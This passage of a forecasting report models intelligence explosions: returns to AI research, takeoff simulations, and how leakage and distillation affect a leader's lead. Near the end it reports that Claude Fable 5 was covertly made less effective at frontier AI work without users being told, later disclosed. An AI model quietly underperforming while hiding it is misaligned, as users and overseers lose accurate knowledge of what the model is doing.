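According to the paper, generation times are highly unlikely to approach zero. Some loops, such as an AI rewriting the software tools around itself, take seconds, but these cover only a small part of what makes AI better at research. Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the slow parts. They suggest that if better algorithms made training 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a bigger model. They expect training time to delay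 an explosion rather than prevent it. Both accounts allow for progress to speed up a great deal, and they differ mainly on how long the speed-up can last.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sketches a plausible sequence. Progress starts at the exponential pace set by human researchers, then accelerates as AI takes over and generation times fall. It settles into a faster exponential once generation times can fall no further, and finally levels off. If a follower trailed the leader by a fixed amount of time, the capability gap between them would widen during the accelerating phase and stay constant once both were on the faster exponential.

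Generation time also affects how large a software gap a given lead produces. If each generation takes three months and doubles the software, a six-month lead contains two generations and produces a fourfold gap. If each generation takes two weeks, the same lead contains 13 generations and produces a gap of about 8,000-fold.

The paper also warns against treating a measured acceleration as proof of an explosion. Monthly growth rates of 10, 20 and then 30 percent would show that growth is faster than exponential, but not that the level will become infinite by some date, because it would stay finite on every date even if the pattern continued forever. Without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, data from a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. Elasticities above 1 are still some evidence for one, but noisy measurements near 1 are little help in predicting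 what comes next.

### Evidence from late 2026

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) is an analysis of these figures for METR, which evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

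An r above 1 could produce such a break, but so could other causes. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its initial training, then solved the problem and could apply two years of accumulated human research and a stock of unused compute all at once. This would explain the steep section of the curve, and it fits the flat section before it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement, including the small test sample and a possible failure to correct for a change in how the models split text into units.

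Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

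Estimating r requires data on research effort as well as software progress. If AI labour counts as research effort, OpenAI's effort was rising steeply over the same months. Sevenfold faster progress would suggest a high r if effort had doubled, but a low r if effort had grown a hundredfold.

Capability scores have followed a different pattern from loss. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of four capability measures and dates it to the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth measure, based on a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, breaks the trend down by company. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late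 2025. Each company sped up once and then improved at a steady rate. The thread suggests that both speed-ups came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which reached Anthropic later. A new method would produce a single increase in pace like this, whereas a self-sustaining acceleration should keep raising the rate of improvement.

AI may still be contributing to progress even if the rate is steady. If improvements get harder to find, steady progress requires growing effort, and AI may be supplying that growth. Its contribution would then offset the rising difficulty without speeding up progress. A steady rate is also weak evidence of what r would be after full automation, because people still do much of the work.

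Direct tests of AI on research tasks give mixed results. In developers' own reports, summarised by Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimization problem, but solved few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (2026), which found weaknesses both in research taste and in carrying ideas out. These results suggest that AI could not yet replace human researchers in all of their work, so the workforce that the basic model assumes did not exist. But benchmark problems differ from those that arise in training a real model, and the tests do not measure how quickly returns to research diminish for a system that can match people.

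The evidence from late 2026 shows AI contributing more to research than it did a year earlier, but doesn't yet show a self-sustaining loop. It hardly narrows the range for r. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), METR's quarterly update for November, also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

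### Either side of 1

Eth and Davidson's range for r is 0.5 to 2. Spreading probability evenly across that range on a log scale gives r an even chance of exceeding 1, while spreading it evenly on a linear scale gives a two-thirds chance. Cunningham and colleagues' central value is exactly 1, and the alternatives in the table above fall on both sides. These estimates don't justify near-certainty that r is above 1, or that it is below 1. The value of r must also fall to zero as software approaches its limits, so even if it were 2 at the start of automation, it would eventually drop below 1.

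If progress is fast enough, even an r below 1 can produce a large temporary gap. Suppose that AI takes over all research when software is doubling once a month, and that there is no penalty for parallel work. At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. The leader still improves about 14-fold in the first six months, so that is the gap when a follower six months behind starts its own automated research. Six months later, the gap has shrunk to about 3-fold. The temporary gap might still be enough for a leader that can act on its advantage within weeks. At r = 3, the software level in the same model becomes infinite in under three months, so the leader would reach some physical or practical limit before the follower had begun automated research.

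Between these extremes, an r above 1 gives the leader an advantage that leakage can easily cancel. In the standard example, r = 1.2 and p = 0.6. If the follower's software doubles every two months and the leader's is eight times as good, the leader's growth rate is about 23 percent higher than the follower's. The gap then widens by about 8 percent a month, and its logarithm grows by just under 4 percent. If leakage closes 4 percent of the logarithmic gap each month, the gap stops growing, even though r is above 1 and both developers are accelerating.

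## What sensitivity runs of single-developer models show

Because r may be above or below 1, modellers try many values of r and the other uncertain inputs and count how often each outcome occurs. The best-known takeoff models each follow a single developer, but their results can still be used to estimate leads, because without leakage an identical follower repeats the leader's progress after a delay. If the leader makes three years' worth of progress in six months, a follower six months behind is then three years' worth of progress behind.

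### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden start the clock when a developer hands all of its research to AI. By this they mean AI that can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. From then on the developer gets no more chips. Each run draws four inputs at random:

| Input | Range | Median | How the draws are spread |
|---|---|---|---|
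| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 to 32 times | 8 times | evenly across doublings |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 to 3.6 | 1.2 | evenly across doublings |
| Distance to the software ceiling | 6 to 16 years of progress | 11 years | evenly |
| Parallelization exponent (p) | 0.15 to 0.6 | 0.3 | evenly across doublings |

Davidson and Houlden treat the first three inputs as key and the fourth as less important. A "year of progress" is the amount AI has recently gained per year from software and compute together, roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. They assume software supplied half of this, so without more compute, one "year of progress" requires two years' worth of software improvement at the usual rate.

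In each run, r falls by the same amount every time software doubles and reaches zero at the ceiling. In the median case, r drops below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to the ceiling, so progress accelerates at first and then slows.

In 57 percent of runs, the developer makes at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18 percent it makes at least ten. For progress within four months, the shares are 41 and 12 percent. Davidson and Houlden advise taking at most one significant figure seriously, so they summarize the one-year results as about 60 and 20 percent.

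These shares apply directly to leads, as long as nothing leaks. In 41 percent of runs, a four-month lead grows at some point into a gap of at least three years of progress, and in 12 percent the gap reaches at least ten years. For a one-year lead, the figures are 57 and 18 percent.

Davidson and Houlden also ran two variants. In one, the developer uses some of its software gains to shorten its training runs, which would otherwise hold up an accelerating project. The results hardly change, partly because the same adjustment softens the later slowdown. The other variant starts earlier, with AI that speeds up research only slightly, and therefore uses a higher median r (1.7) and a more distant ceiling (14 years). The share of runs with three years of progress in one year rises only from 56 to 59 percent, but the share with ten years rises from 17 to 32 percent.

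### Which input moves the gap most

The next table is an original calculation using Davidson and Houlden's equations. It shows the gap that a six-month lead produces by the time the follower automates its own research. With all four inputs at their medians, the gap is 2.4 years of progress. Each row moves one input to the ends of its range.

| Input changed | Gap at the low end | Gap at the high end |
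|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (0.4 or 3.6) | 0.8 years | 10.9 years |
| Initial speed-up (2 or 32 times) | 0.5 years | 5.9 years |
| Parallelization exponent (0.15 or 0.6) | 2.2 years | 3.0 years |
| Distance to the ceiling (6 or 16 years) | 2.2 years | 2.5 years |

The gap is most sensitive to the returns to software research (r), mainly when r is increased. Halving either r or the initial speed-up cuts the gap to about 1.1 years. Doubling the initial speed-up raises it to 4.4 years, while doubling r raises it to about 10 because the acceleration compounds.

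Changing one input at a time understates the effect of the ceiling. At the median r, the leader is still far from the ceiling after six months, so moving the ceiling has little effect on the gap. With r at 3.6, the leader has almost reached the ceiling by then, so the gap is about 6 years if the ceiling is set 6 years away and about 16 if it is set 16 years away.

The published shares can also be compared with a version that has no feedback, in which software keeps its initial speed until it reaches the ceiling and r has no effect. Three years of progress in one year then requires an initial speed-up of at least 6, and 60 percent of the draws are that high.

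| Result | Published share of runs | Share without feedback (original calculation) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years of progress in 1 year | 57 percent | 60 percent |
| 10 years in 1 year | 18 percent | 10 percent |
| 3 years in 4 months | 41 percent | 21 percent |
| 10 years in 4 months | 12 percent | none |

The most quoted result, about 60 percent, would be nearly the same if AI did not improve itself after the initial jump. Feedback speeds up some runs and slows down others, and over a year the two effects happen to cancel. Over four months they don't, and feedback roughly doubles the share of runs with three years of progress. The four-month results, which depend on r, are more relevant to leads of a few months.

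### Guesses inside the simulation

Percentages from thousands of random draws can look more reliable than the inputs they depend on. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge this with the phrase "garbage in, garbage out" and call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Much as Eth and Davidson did, they adjusted the computer vision estimate up to about 4 and then back down to reach their median r of 1.2. They also describe the distance to the ceiling as especially uncertain and partly guesswork.

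Davidson and Houlden set the median initial speed-up in software progress at 8, below three estimates of it. Five AI researchers gave answers that implied a speed-up of about tenfold when asked directly, and 28-fold when they estimated the sources of the gain separately. A simple economic model gave 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose the lower figure to be conservative, since weaker AI systems would already have made some of the easier discoveries. If the range ran from 4 to 64 instead of from 2 to 32, the 60 percent in the version without feedback would become 85 percent.

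### The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, used a different method for the AI 2027 scenario. They defined a series of milestones and estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each to the next without AI or extra compute. They then divided these times by the speed-up from AI, which they assumed would grow between milestones.

| Milestone | Speed-up of software research | Human-only time to the next milestone | Median date |
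|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years (with a 15 percent chance of none) | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

More than a century of human research fits into about a year. If the median dates are treated as one path, the leader reaches superintelligence in April 2028. A follower six months behind is then where the leader was in October 2027, just short of having a superintelligent AI researcher. Unaided humans would need about a century to close that gap.

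The 80 percent interval for the time humans alone would need to complete the last step runs from 2.4 to a million years, and the interval for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Davidson and Houlden roughly estimate that their model gives about a 20 percent chance of an explosion faster than the AI 2027 median.

Eli Lifland, a researcher at the AI Futures Project, discussed the method's weaknesses in episode 50 (2026) of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research. He considered the human-only times the weakest part because it is hard to know even how to ask people about them. Some came from Kokotajlo's own ideas, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from those to the later milestones.

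The companion forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive had a more definite error. Its model had software improving twice as fast for as long as AI doubled researchers' productivity, even though improvements get harder to find. Lifland gave the example of an AI that would speed up today's research a million times but would make very little progress close to the limits of software.

Outside critics found other problems in that forecast. It relied on AI's time horizon, the length of coding task (measured by how long people take) that an AI can complete. In many runs, each doubling of the time horizon took 10 percent less time than the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take only ten times as long as the first, so the time horizon becomes infinite by a fixed date. One reader who analyzed the model found that its forecasts therefore hardly depended on the starting time horizon,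 which should have been one of the most informative inputs.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data and get an infinite time horizon in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland replied that this was unavoidable until forecasters agreed on which trend to extrapolate and what level of it would count as full automation. He said that the critics Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous titotal had found real faults in the forecast, but he rejected titotal's view that such modelling has little value.

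### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaced both forecasts in December 2025. Unlike the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, it includes growth in compute and counts experiments as a limit on progress. With Lifland's median inputs, it predicts a superhuman coder about five years later than the old model did. The project attributed roughly two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before full coding automation, one to including experiments, one to slower growth in compute and staff, and one to other revised estimates. About three of the five years came mostly from changes to the model's structure.

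On AXRP, Lifland explained that progress in the model accelerates if m is larger than β. Here m is the number of tenfold increases in research effort that a tenfold gain in software efficiency produces through better taste alone, and β is the number of tenfold increases in accumulated research needed for a tenfold gain in software efficiency. The ratio m/β therefore plays the same role as r.

With Lifland's December 2025 inputs, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, a ratio of 0.79. At that ratio, each doubling of AI's effect on research would take about 20 percent longer than the last if taste were the only thing improving. But the inputs were uncertain enough that doublings got faster in 38 percent of the simulations, and in 17 percent the feedback was at least as strong as in the AI 2027 forecast.

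In the model's sensitivity analysis, the date of the Automated Coder depended most on how the time horizon grows. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), changing whether successive doublings get easier could move that date from 2028 to 2049. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depended most on the "taste slope", or how much AI's research taste improves as effective compute grows.

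Small revisions to the taste slope matter because m/β is close to 1. In mid-2026 Lifland raised his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3 and his estimate of how much better the top researchers are than the median from 3.7 to 4 times. If β stayed the same, these two changes would raise m/β from 0.79 to about 0.91. Kokotajlo's slope of 3 would raise it to about 1.19. (Both ratios are original calculations.) Two forecasters who work together and use the same model can therefore disagree about whether a fixed lead produces a widening gap, because they choose different values for the taste slope, which nobody has measured well.

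The date of automation also affects the speed of takeoff. An early user of the model noticed that removing the assumption of ever-faster time horizon doublings increased the time between Automated Coder and superintelligence from 2.7 years to over 4. One of the model's developers then delayed the Automated Coder to around the start of 2040 in two separate runs, one changing that assumption and the other lengthening the current doubling time. In both runs, superintelligence followed about four years and two months later. The developer attributed the slower takeoff to compute growing more slowly by then.

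A six-month lead is less valuable if takeoff starts later, because the takeoff also lasts longer. The lead is 19 percent of a 2.7-year takeoff but only 12 percent of a 4.2-year one. Kokotajlo has doubts about this result because he suspects that a later takeoff might be extremely fast, since developers would have accumulated so many chips by the time they found a method that worked.

Lifland's own median estimate for the time from Automated Coder to superintelligence was two years, and he gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take more than ten. A six-month lead would be a quarter of a two-year period, but less than a twentieth of one longer than ten years.

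The forecasts changed again during 2026. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The next update added two ways of estimating the date, from how much AI speeds up coding and from AI companies' revenue, and Kokotajlo got much the same answer from all three methods. That update also began to simulate the training runs that a developer needs before it can use its new discoveries, which made takeoff somewhat slower. Of these changes, only the slower takeoff directly reduces the gap that a given lead produces.

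### A simpler version of the same model

METR's model reduces the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs to eight. It leaves out research taste as a separate skill and assumes that AI never fully automates research. Its median date for 99 percent automation is still 2032. A steeper rise in difficulty and a slower conversion of capability into automation delay that date most. The relative importance of labour and compute hardly matters, since both grow quickly.

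In most runs, software efficiency grows between a thousandfold and ten-million-fold by 2035, which is slower than exponential growth. At the average rate over the nine years from January 2026, a six-month lead gives a gap of only about 1.5- to 2.4-fold in software efficiency (an original calculation). At the model's assumed pace for January 2026, fivefold a year, the gap would be about 2.2-fold.

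With Davidson and Houlden's median inputs, a six-month lead produces a gap of 2.4 years of progress, equivalent to a more than 250-fold difference in effective compute. METR's model produces a smaller gap. The two models disagree far more about the size of this gap than about whether AI will soon do most AI research. METR's model deliberately excludes the phase in which superhuman research taste could speed up progress further, so its result is not evidence against a large gap later.

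### Reruns of Davidson's 2023 model

Davidson's 2023 takeoff report, published by Open Philanthropy, came with an online version that let readers change the inputs. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes this version, which also included a simulation with 10,000 random draws and what Epoch AI called a "superficial" analysis of which inputs mattered.

One reader lowered the model's parallelization exponent from 0.7 to 0.1, so that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 7 percent instead of 62 percent. On the model's best-guess settings, the change delayed full automation by about five years from 2040. Kokotajlo repeated the test and found a delay of two years on the aggressive settings, which otherwise reached full automation in 2027, and three years on his own settings. He wrote that he had not realized how sensitive the model was to this input.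 The delay depends on the other settings because a heavier penalty for adding researchers has less time to accumulate in a run that finishes early.

Kokotajlo also argued for doubling the model's returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, because he thought the empirical estimate, which Davidson had halved, fitted the evidence better. His own run used the higher returns, cut the compute needed to train human-level AI from 10^36 to 3 × 10^29 operations, and narrowed the gap in compute between partial and full automation from 10,000-fold to 100-fold. In that run, AI does 32 percent of AI research tasks in 2026, and runaway progress begins in mid-2028. Because he changed three inputs at once, the run does not show how much of the difference came from the higher returns.

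These reruns are now mainly of historical interest because compute and algorithms have both advanced faster than Davidson expected in 2023. With updated data, his model gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s instead of 2040. Even a ten-year shift in the date would not by itself show which developer would be ahead, since it would delay or advance both.

### One developer by assumption

Davidson and Houlden's simulation, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast, the AI Futures Model, METR's simplification and Davidson's 2023 model all vary the date or speed of progress, but none includes a second developer, so the share of their runs with a given result is not the probability that one developer wins.

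The single leading company in AI 2027 was also an assumption, and it partly reflected when the scenario was written. Lifland told AXRP that when work began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and the simplest prediction was that this would continue. By publication, the race looked closer, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting the whole story. He now considers a close race more likely and thinks he could have foreseen it, because OpenAI's early lead came mostly from using more compute than its rivals, and compute did not stay concentrated.

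Lifland nevertheless expects some advantages to grow for whoever is ahead. Two months is a large lead in a fast takeoff, and a company with better AI gets more value from each chip, so it might be able to buy chips from its weaker rivals. It might also win over a government that prefers to rely on one supplier. He was unsure how strong these effects would be, and the models have no input for them.

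## Leakage from the leader to the follower

A follower that works everything out for itself stays a fixed time behind the leader, but real followers also learn from what the leader does. The leakage rate, δ, is the share of the gap that this learning closes each month. With feedback, the gap may still widen if leakage is too low. This casts doubt on one common view, summarized by RAND, that early leads in AI always erode and the main uncertainty is how fast.

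### How advances reach a follower

The simplest channel is publication, and even an announcement can help a follower catch up. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it included a graph of performance against the computing power used to answer. Forethought thinks that this alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A rival that knows an approach works can commit to it without first testing the alternatives.

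Staff who change employers bring knowledge that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed. Spies and hackers can steal the same knowledge, and a thief who copies a model's weights gets the finished model at once. Rivals can also buy a product and take it apart. Forethought considers it unrealistic to stop another country from obtaining chips, phones or robots to take apart.

Capabilities also leak through distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. One of them, MiniMax, accounted for over 13 million. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Another,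 DeepSeek, had Claude grade answers, which produces scores for reinforcement learning. According to Just Security, OpenAI and Google disclosed similar attempts in the same month. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, describes increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' output.

None of this shows how much distillation adds to δ. Anthropic attributes a significant part of the three developers' progress to distillation but does not estimate how far behind they would be without it. The company also supports export controls on chips, and its claim that rivals progressed by copying strengthens the case for them. Anthropic adds that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, so a follower with little compute may not be able to take full advantage of it.

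Leakage can also run from the follower to the leader. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

Some advances stay private. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Progress shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given benchmark score 7.5-fold over that period, but the most efficient developer needed only about a sixtieth of the compute that small developers needed for the same score. That developer may not have created all of this advantage itself, since it includes the benefit of training on a stronger "teacher" model, which could belong to a rival. At the frontier, compute explained 80 to 90 percent of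 performance, and a follower cannot copy compute the way it can copy a method.

### The break-even leakage rate

Let g be the natural logarithm of the capability gap, so that g is 0 when the two developers are level and about 2.3 when the leader is ten times as good. Give both developers the same compute, and let leakage add δ × g to the follower's growth rate:

leader's growth rate = k × (leader's A)^(p − d)

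follower's growth rate = k × (follower's A)^(p − d) + δ × g

The log gap grows by the difference between these two rates. When the gap is small, the leader's research outpaces the follower's own by about (p − d) × g × the leader's growth rate. Subtracting leakage and dividing by g gives:

growth rate of the log gap ≈ (p − d) × leader's growth rate − δ

The right-hand side is the net feedback. A small gap widens only while (p − d) times the leader's growth rate exceeds the leakage rate δ. The break-even leakage rate is the value of δ at which the two are equal. If r is 1 or less, p − d is zero or negative, so the log gap cannot widen at any leakage rate.

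The figures that follow are original calculations based on the standard example, with r = 1.2 and p = 0.6. In month 0 the leader's software doubles every two months, a growth rate of 0.347 a month. Multiplying by p − d, which is 0.1, gives a break-even rate of about 3.5 percent a month. Leakage at that rate would halve the log gap in 20 months if nothing else changed it. By month 20 the leader's software doubles every 19 days, and the break-even rate has risen to about 11 percent. (Gan's calibration uses a leakage rate of 10.6 percent, though for a gap in a capability index rather than in the logarithm of software.)

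The break-even rate is very sensitive to r. Increasing r from 1.2 to 2 raises the starting rate from 3.5 percent to 10 percent. The rate halves if p is 0.3 and r stays at 1.2, and it doubles if software progresses twice as fast.

The next table shows the results of the full equations for the standard example. Leakage begins in month 6, when the follower automates its research and the gap is about 10-fold.

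| Monthly leakage | Gap in month 12 | Gap in month 20 | Time lead in month 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 21-fold | 177-fold | 6 months |
| 2 percent | 15-fold | 54-fold | 4.3 months |
| 5 percent | 9.7-fold | 15-fold | 2.7 months |
| 10 percent | 5.4-fold | 4.0-fold | 1.3 months |
| 20 percent | 2.5-fold | 1.4-fold | 0.3 months |

Even 5 percent leakage a month removes most of the 177-fold gap. At that rate, the gap narrows slightly until about month 11 and then widens, because the leader's growth rate keeps rising while the leakage rate stays constant. With 10 percent leakage, the gap starts to widen just before month 20.

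The time lead shrinks in every row with leakage, including those where the capability gap grows. For a small gap, the time lead is roughly the log gap divided by the leader's growth rate. Feedback raises the log gap and the growth rate at the same pace, so its effect cancels out and the time lead shrinks by a share δ each month whatever the value of r. In the 5 percent row, the follower's lag falls from six months to under three while the leader's software goes from 10 times to 15 times as good as the follower's. An observer who saw only the lag might conclude that the race was getting closer.

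These results assume that a follower gains in proportion to how far behind it is. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) offers some support. It compares developers' strengths across categories of task and finds that developers improved by 4.8 points more where their gap to the best rival was 10 points larger. The pattern held for 10 of 12 developers. But the 4.8 points are not a measurement of leakage, for two reasons. Random error in the scores would produce some of this pattern, since a model that scores low by chance tends to be followed by one that scores higher. Developers also caught up mainly where they were weak themselves, rather than where a rival was unusually strong, which could mean that they still had easy improvements left to make.

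*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes that smaller developers catch up in the long run even if leading companies keep many of their innovations secret, as long as some shared progress continues. This no longer follows with feedback, because if r is above 1 and leakage is positive but below the break-even rate, the gap widens for as long as the acceleration lasts.

### Does leakage speed up with the leader?

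In the table, a leader facing 5 or 10 percent leakage eventually pulls away only because δ is constant. If leakage sped up along with research, the leader might never pull away. In their 2025 debate, Kokotajlo argued that ideas spread at human pace, while Davidson argued that AI would speed up copying as well as invention.

Kokotajlo also argued, in the comments on Forethought's essay, that some channels for leakage would close. Once AI has replaced a company's researchers, no employees are left to take secrets to a rival, and a human spy cannot join a workforce of AIs in a data centre. He thought a company would find it much easier to stop its AIs from leaking than to stop a whole industry of people. He also expected a leader further into an intelligence explosion to be much harder to hack.

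Davidson agreed that spying and hacking would decline but guessed that they account for a small minority of diffusion. He thought that selling and publicizing o1 had probably mattered more. In a faster economy, companies would also ship products and adopt new technology faster, which would give rivals more to copy. Kokotajlo granted that some products might spread faster.

Kokotajlo used the *AI 2027* scenario to consider followers that have capable AI of their own. In the scenario, a project six months behind the leader doesn't yet have AI that matches the best human researchers when the leader's algorithmic progress is running at 100 times its normal pace. A follower three months behind might need only a month or two to reverse-engineer a product, but the product would probably be obsolete by then.

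The two positions correspond to different terms in a simple equation. Let part of the leakage have a fixed monthly rate, a, and let the rest rise in proportion to the leader's growth rate:

δ = a + c × leader's growth rate

The gap then widens only if:

(p − d − c) × leader's growth rate > a

If c is zero, which is close to Kokotajlo's picture, a leader with r above 1 pulls away once it is growing fast enough. If all leakage speeds up with the leader, a is zero and the leader's speed doesn't affect whether the gap widens. The gap widens if p − d is larger than c and closes if it is smaller. In the standard example, the dividing line is c = 0.1, at which about 7 percent of the log gap leaks away each time the leader's software doubles.

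Suppose leakage starts at 5 percent a month and rises with the leader's growth rate, reaching 16 percent by month 20. The gap in month 20 is then about 4-fold and still closing, compared with 15-fold if leakage stays at 5 percent. In a mixed case with a = 2 percent and c = 0.05, the gap widens only once the leader's software doubles more often than every 1.7 months.

In a fast takeoff, a small leak that runs at machine speed therefore threatens the leader more than a larger one that runs at human speed. Staff moves and ordinary espionage mostly belong in a, and automation may shrink them. Distillation seems to belong at least partly in c, since MiniMax needed only a day to redirect its collection to a new model, though the follower must still train on the outputs it collects. Reverse engineering depends on how good the follower's own AI is, so c may fall as the follower drops further behind.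 This would make a large gap harder to close than the equation implies.

Leakage also depends on market structure. Davidson pointed out that if two American projects were equally advanced, competition between them could give foreign companies access to AI for a wide range of tasks, including copying American technology. A single project that also developed the new technology would have a strong incentive to stop its customers from using its AI to copy that technology. Forethought's essay concludes that blocking diffusion from a whole country would take a large government effort, because many companies would have to give up profitable sales.

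### Research with the leader's own model

Leakage can keep pace with the leader's progress if followers can use the leader's models. In Whitfill's example, a follower uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9, which it can do without learning how OpenAI built GPT-8. Whitfill asked whether OpenAI could legally or technically stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, and doubted that anyone had shown it could.

The growth equation indicates how much a release gives away. (This too is an original calculation.) Suppose the follower does its research with the leader's released model, and that its budget buys as much work from this model as the same compute would provide. Let w be the released model's position between the follower's own best software and the leader's best internal software, from 0 to 1 on a logarithmic scale. The release then acts like leakage with c = p × w, and the gap stops widening when:

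w = 1 − 1/r

At r = 1.2, a released model that covers one-sixth of the distance from the follower to the leader is enough to stop the gap from growing, even with no other leakage. If the leader is six months ahead, the released model needs to be about a month better than the follower's own. At r = 2, it would have to cover half the distance.

If the leader releases its best AI model, w is 1 and the gap closes quickly, by about 17 percent a month at the start of the standard example. But the follower does not overtake the leader in this mathematical model. The two have the same AI researchers and the leader starts from better software, so Whitfill's follower would need something else to get ahead, such as extra compute or a pause by the leader.

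People replying to Whitfill suggested that leaders would use their best models internally and sell weaker, narrower ones, or sell only the products that the AI makes. Leaders could also limit how much work outsiders can buy, which matters if automated research takes a lot of compute. One person noted that OpenAI already hid its reasoning models' full chains of thought so that competitors could not train on them. None of these measures protects a leader whose model weights are stolen.

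Each also has a drawback. A leader that holds back its best model gives up revenue that could have paid for chips, and a competitor may sell something better. But even a short period of exclusive use is valuable when progress is fast. Willison (2026), on an AI weblog, discusses a chart in which daily AI spending per researcher rose from about $150 in July 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. His best guess is that OpenAI's staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

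Anthropic tried to sell a model while restricting its use for frontier AI development. In June 2026 Willison quoted documentation for Claude Fable 5 about new measures that made the model less effective at this work, such as building the systems that train large models. The measures were meant to enforce the ban in Anthropic's terms on using Claude to develop competing models. At first Anthropic did not tell users when the measures were in effect. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) reports that researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Anthropic apologized and made the limits visible, but Willison notes that it kept them.

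A leader can therefore try to lower w for its rivals without lowering it for other customers. Shen (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*, reports that experts expected the limits to cause difficulties for Chinese developers. How well the limits work depends on how reliably the leader can recognize the relevant requests, and much AI research is ordinary programming that a rival could split into harmless-looking pieces.

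Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison quotes, objected that the policy increases the imbalance of power because Anthropic can still use its top model for frontier research. He suggested that a company wanting to slow recursive self-improvement should bar itself from using its top model for that research while giving everyone else access. In the equation, his proposal would give rivals the full benefit of the released model and remove the leader's feedback.

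### When shared advances drive the feedback

So far, leakage has helped the follower and left the leader's growth unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences, allows advances to flow in every direction. Its central quantity is a reproduction number, similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χ × a / σ

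Here, a is how strongly better AI raises research productivity (not the fixed leakage rate above), χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment, and σ is how quickly research gets harder. R compares feedback with rising difficulty, much as r does. A small improvement leads to larger improvements in later development cycles if R is above 1, but its effect fades if R is below 1.

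When there are several developers or countries, each has its own reproduction number, and other numbers measure how strongly one actor's improvements raise another's productivity. Burtsev arranges all these numbers in a matrix. The network as a whole amplifies improvements if the matrix's spectral radius, the largest factor by which it can keep multiplying a pattern of improvements, exceeds 1. This can happen even if every actor's own number is below 1.

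Suppose two identical blocs each have an own number of 0.8 and a transfer of 0.35 from the other bloc. If both improve by one unit, each gets back 0.8 from its own work and 0.35 from the other's, or 1.15 in total, so their joint progress amplifies itself and the network is explosive. If one bloc is a unit ahead, it gets back 0.8 from that unit while the other gets 0.35, so the gap shrinks to 0.45 and continues to close.

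| Each bloc's own number | Transfer | Factor for joint progress | Factor for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.35 | 1.15 | 0.45 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.35 | 1.45 | 0.75 |
| 1.1 | 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.05 |

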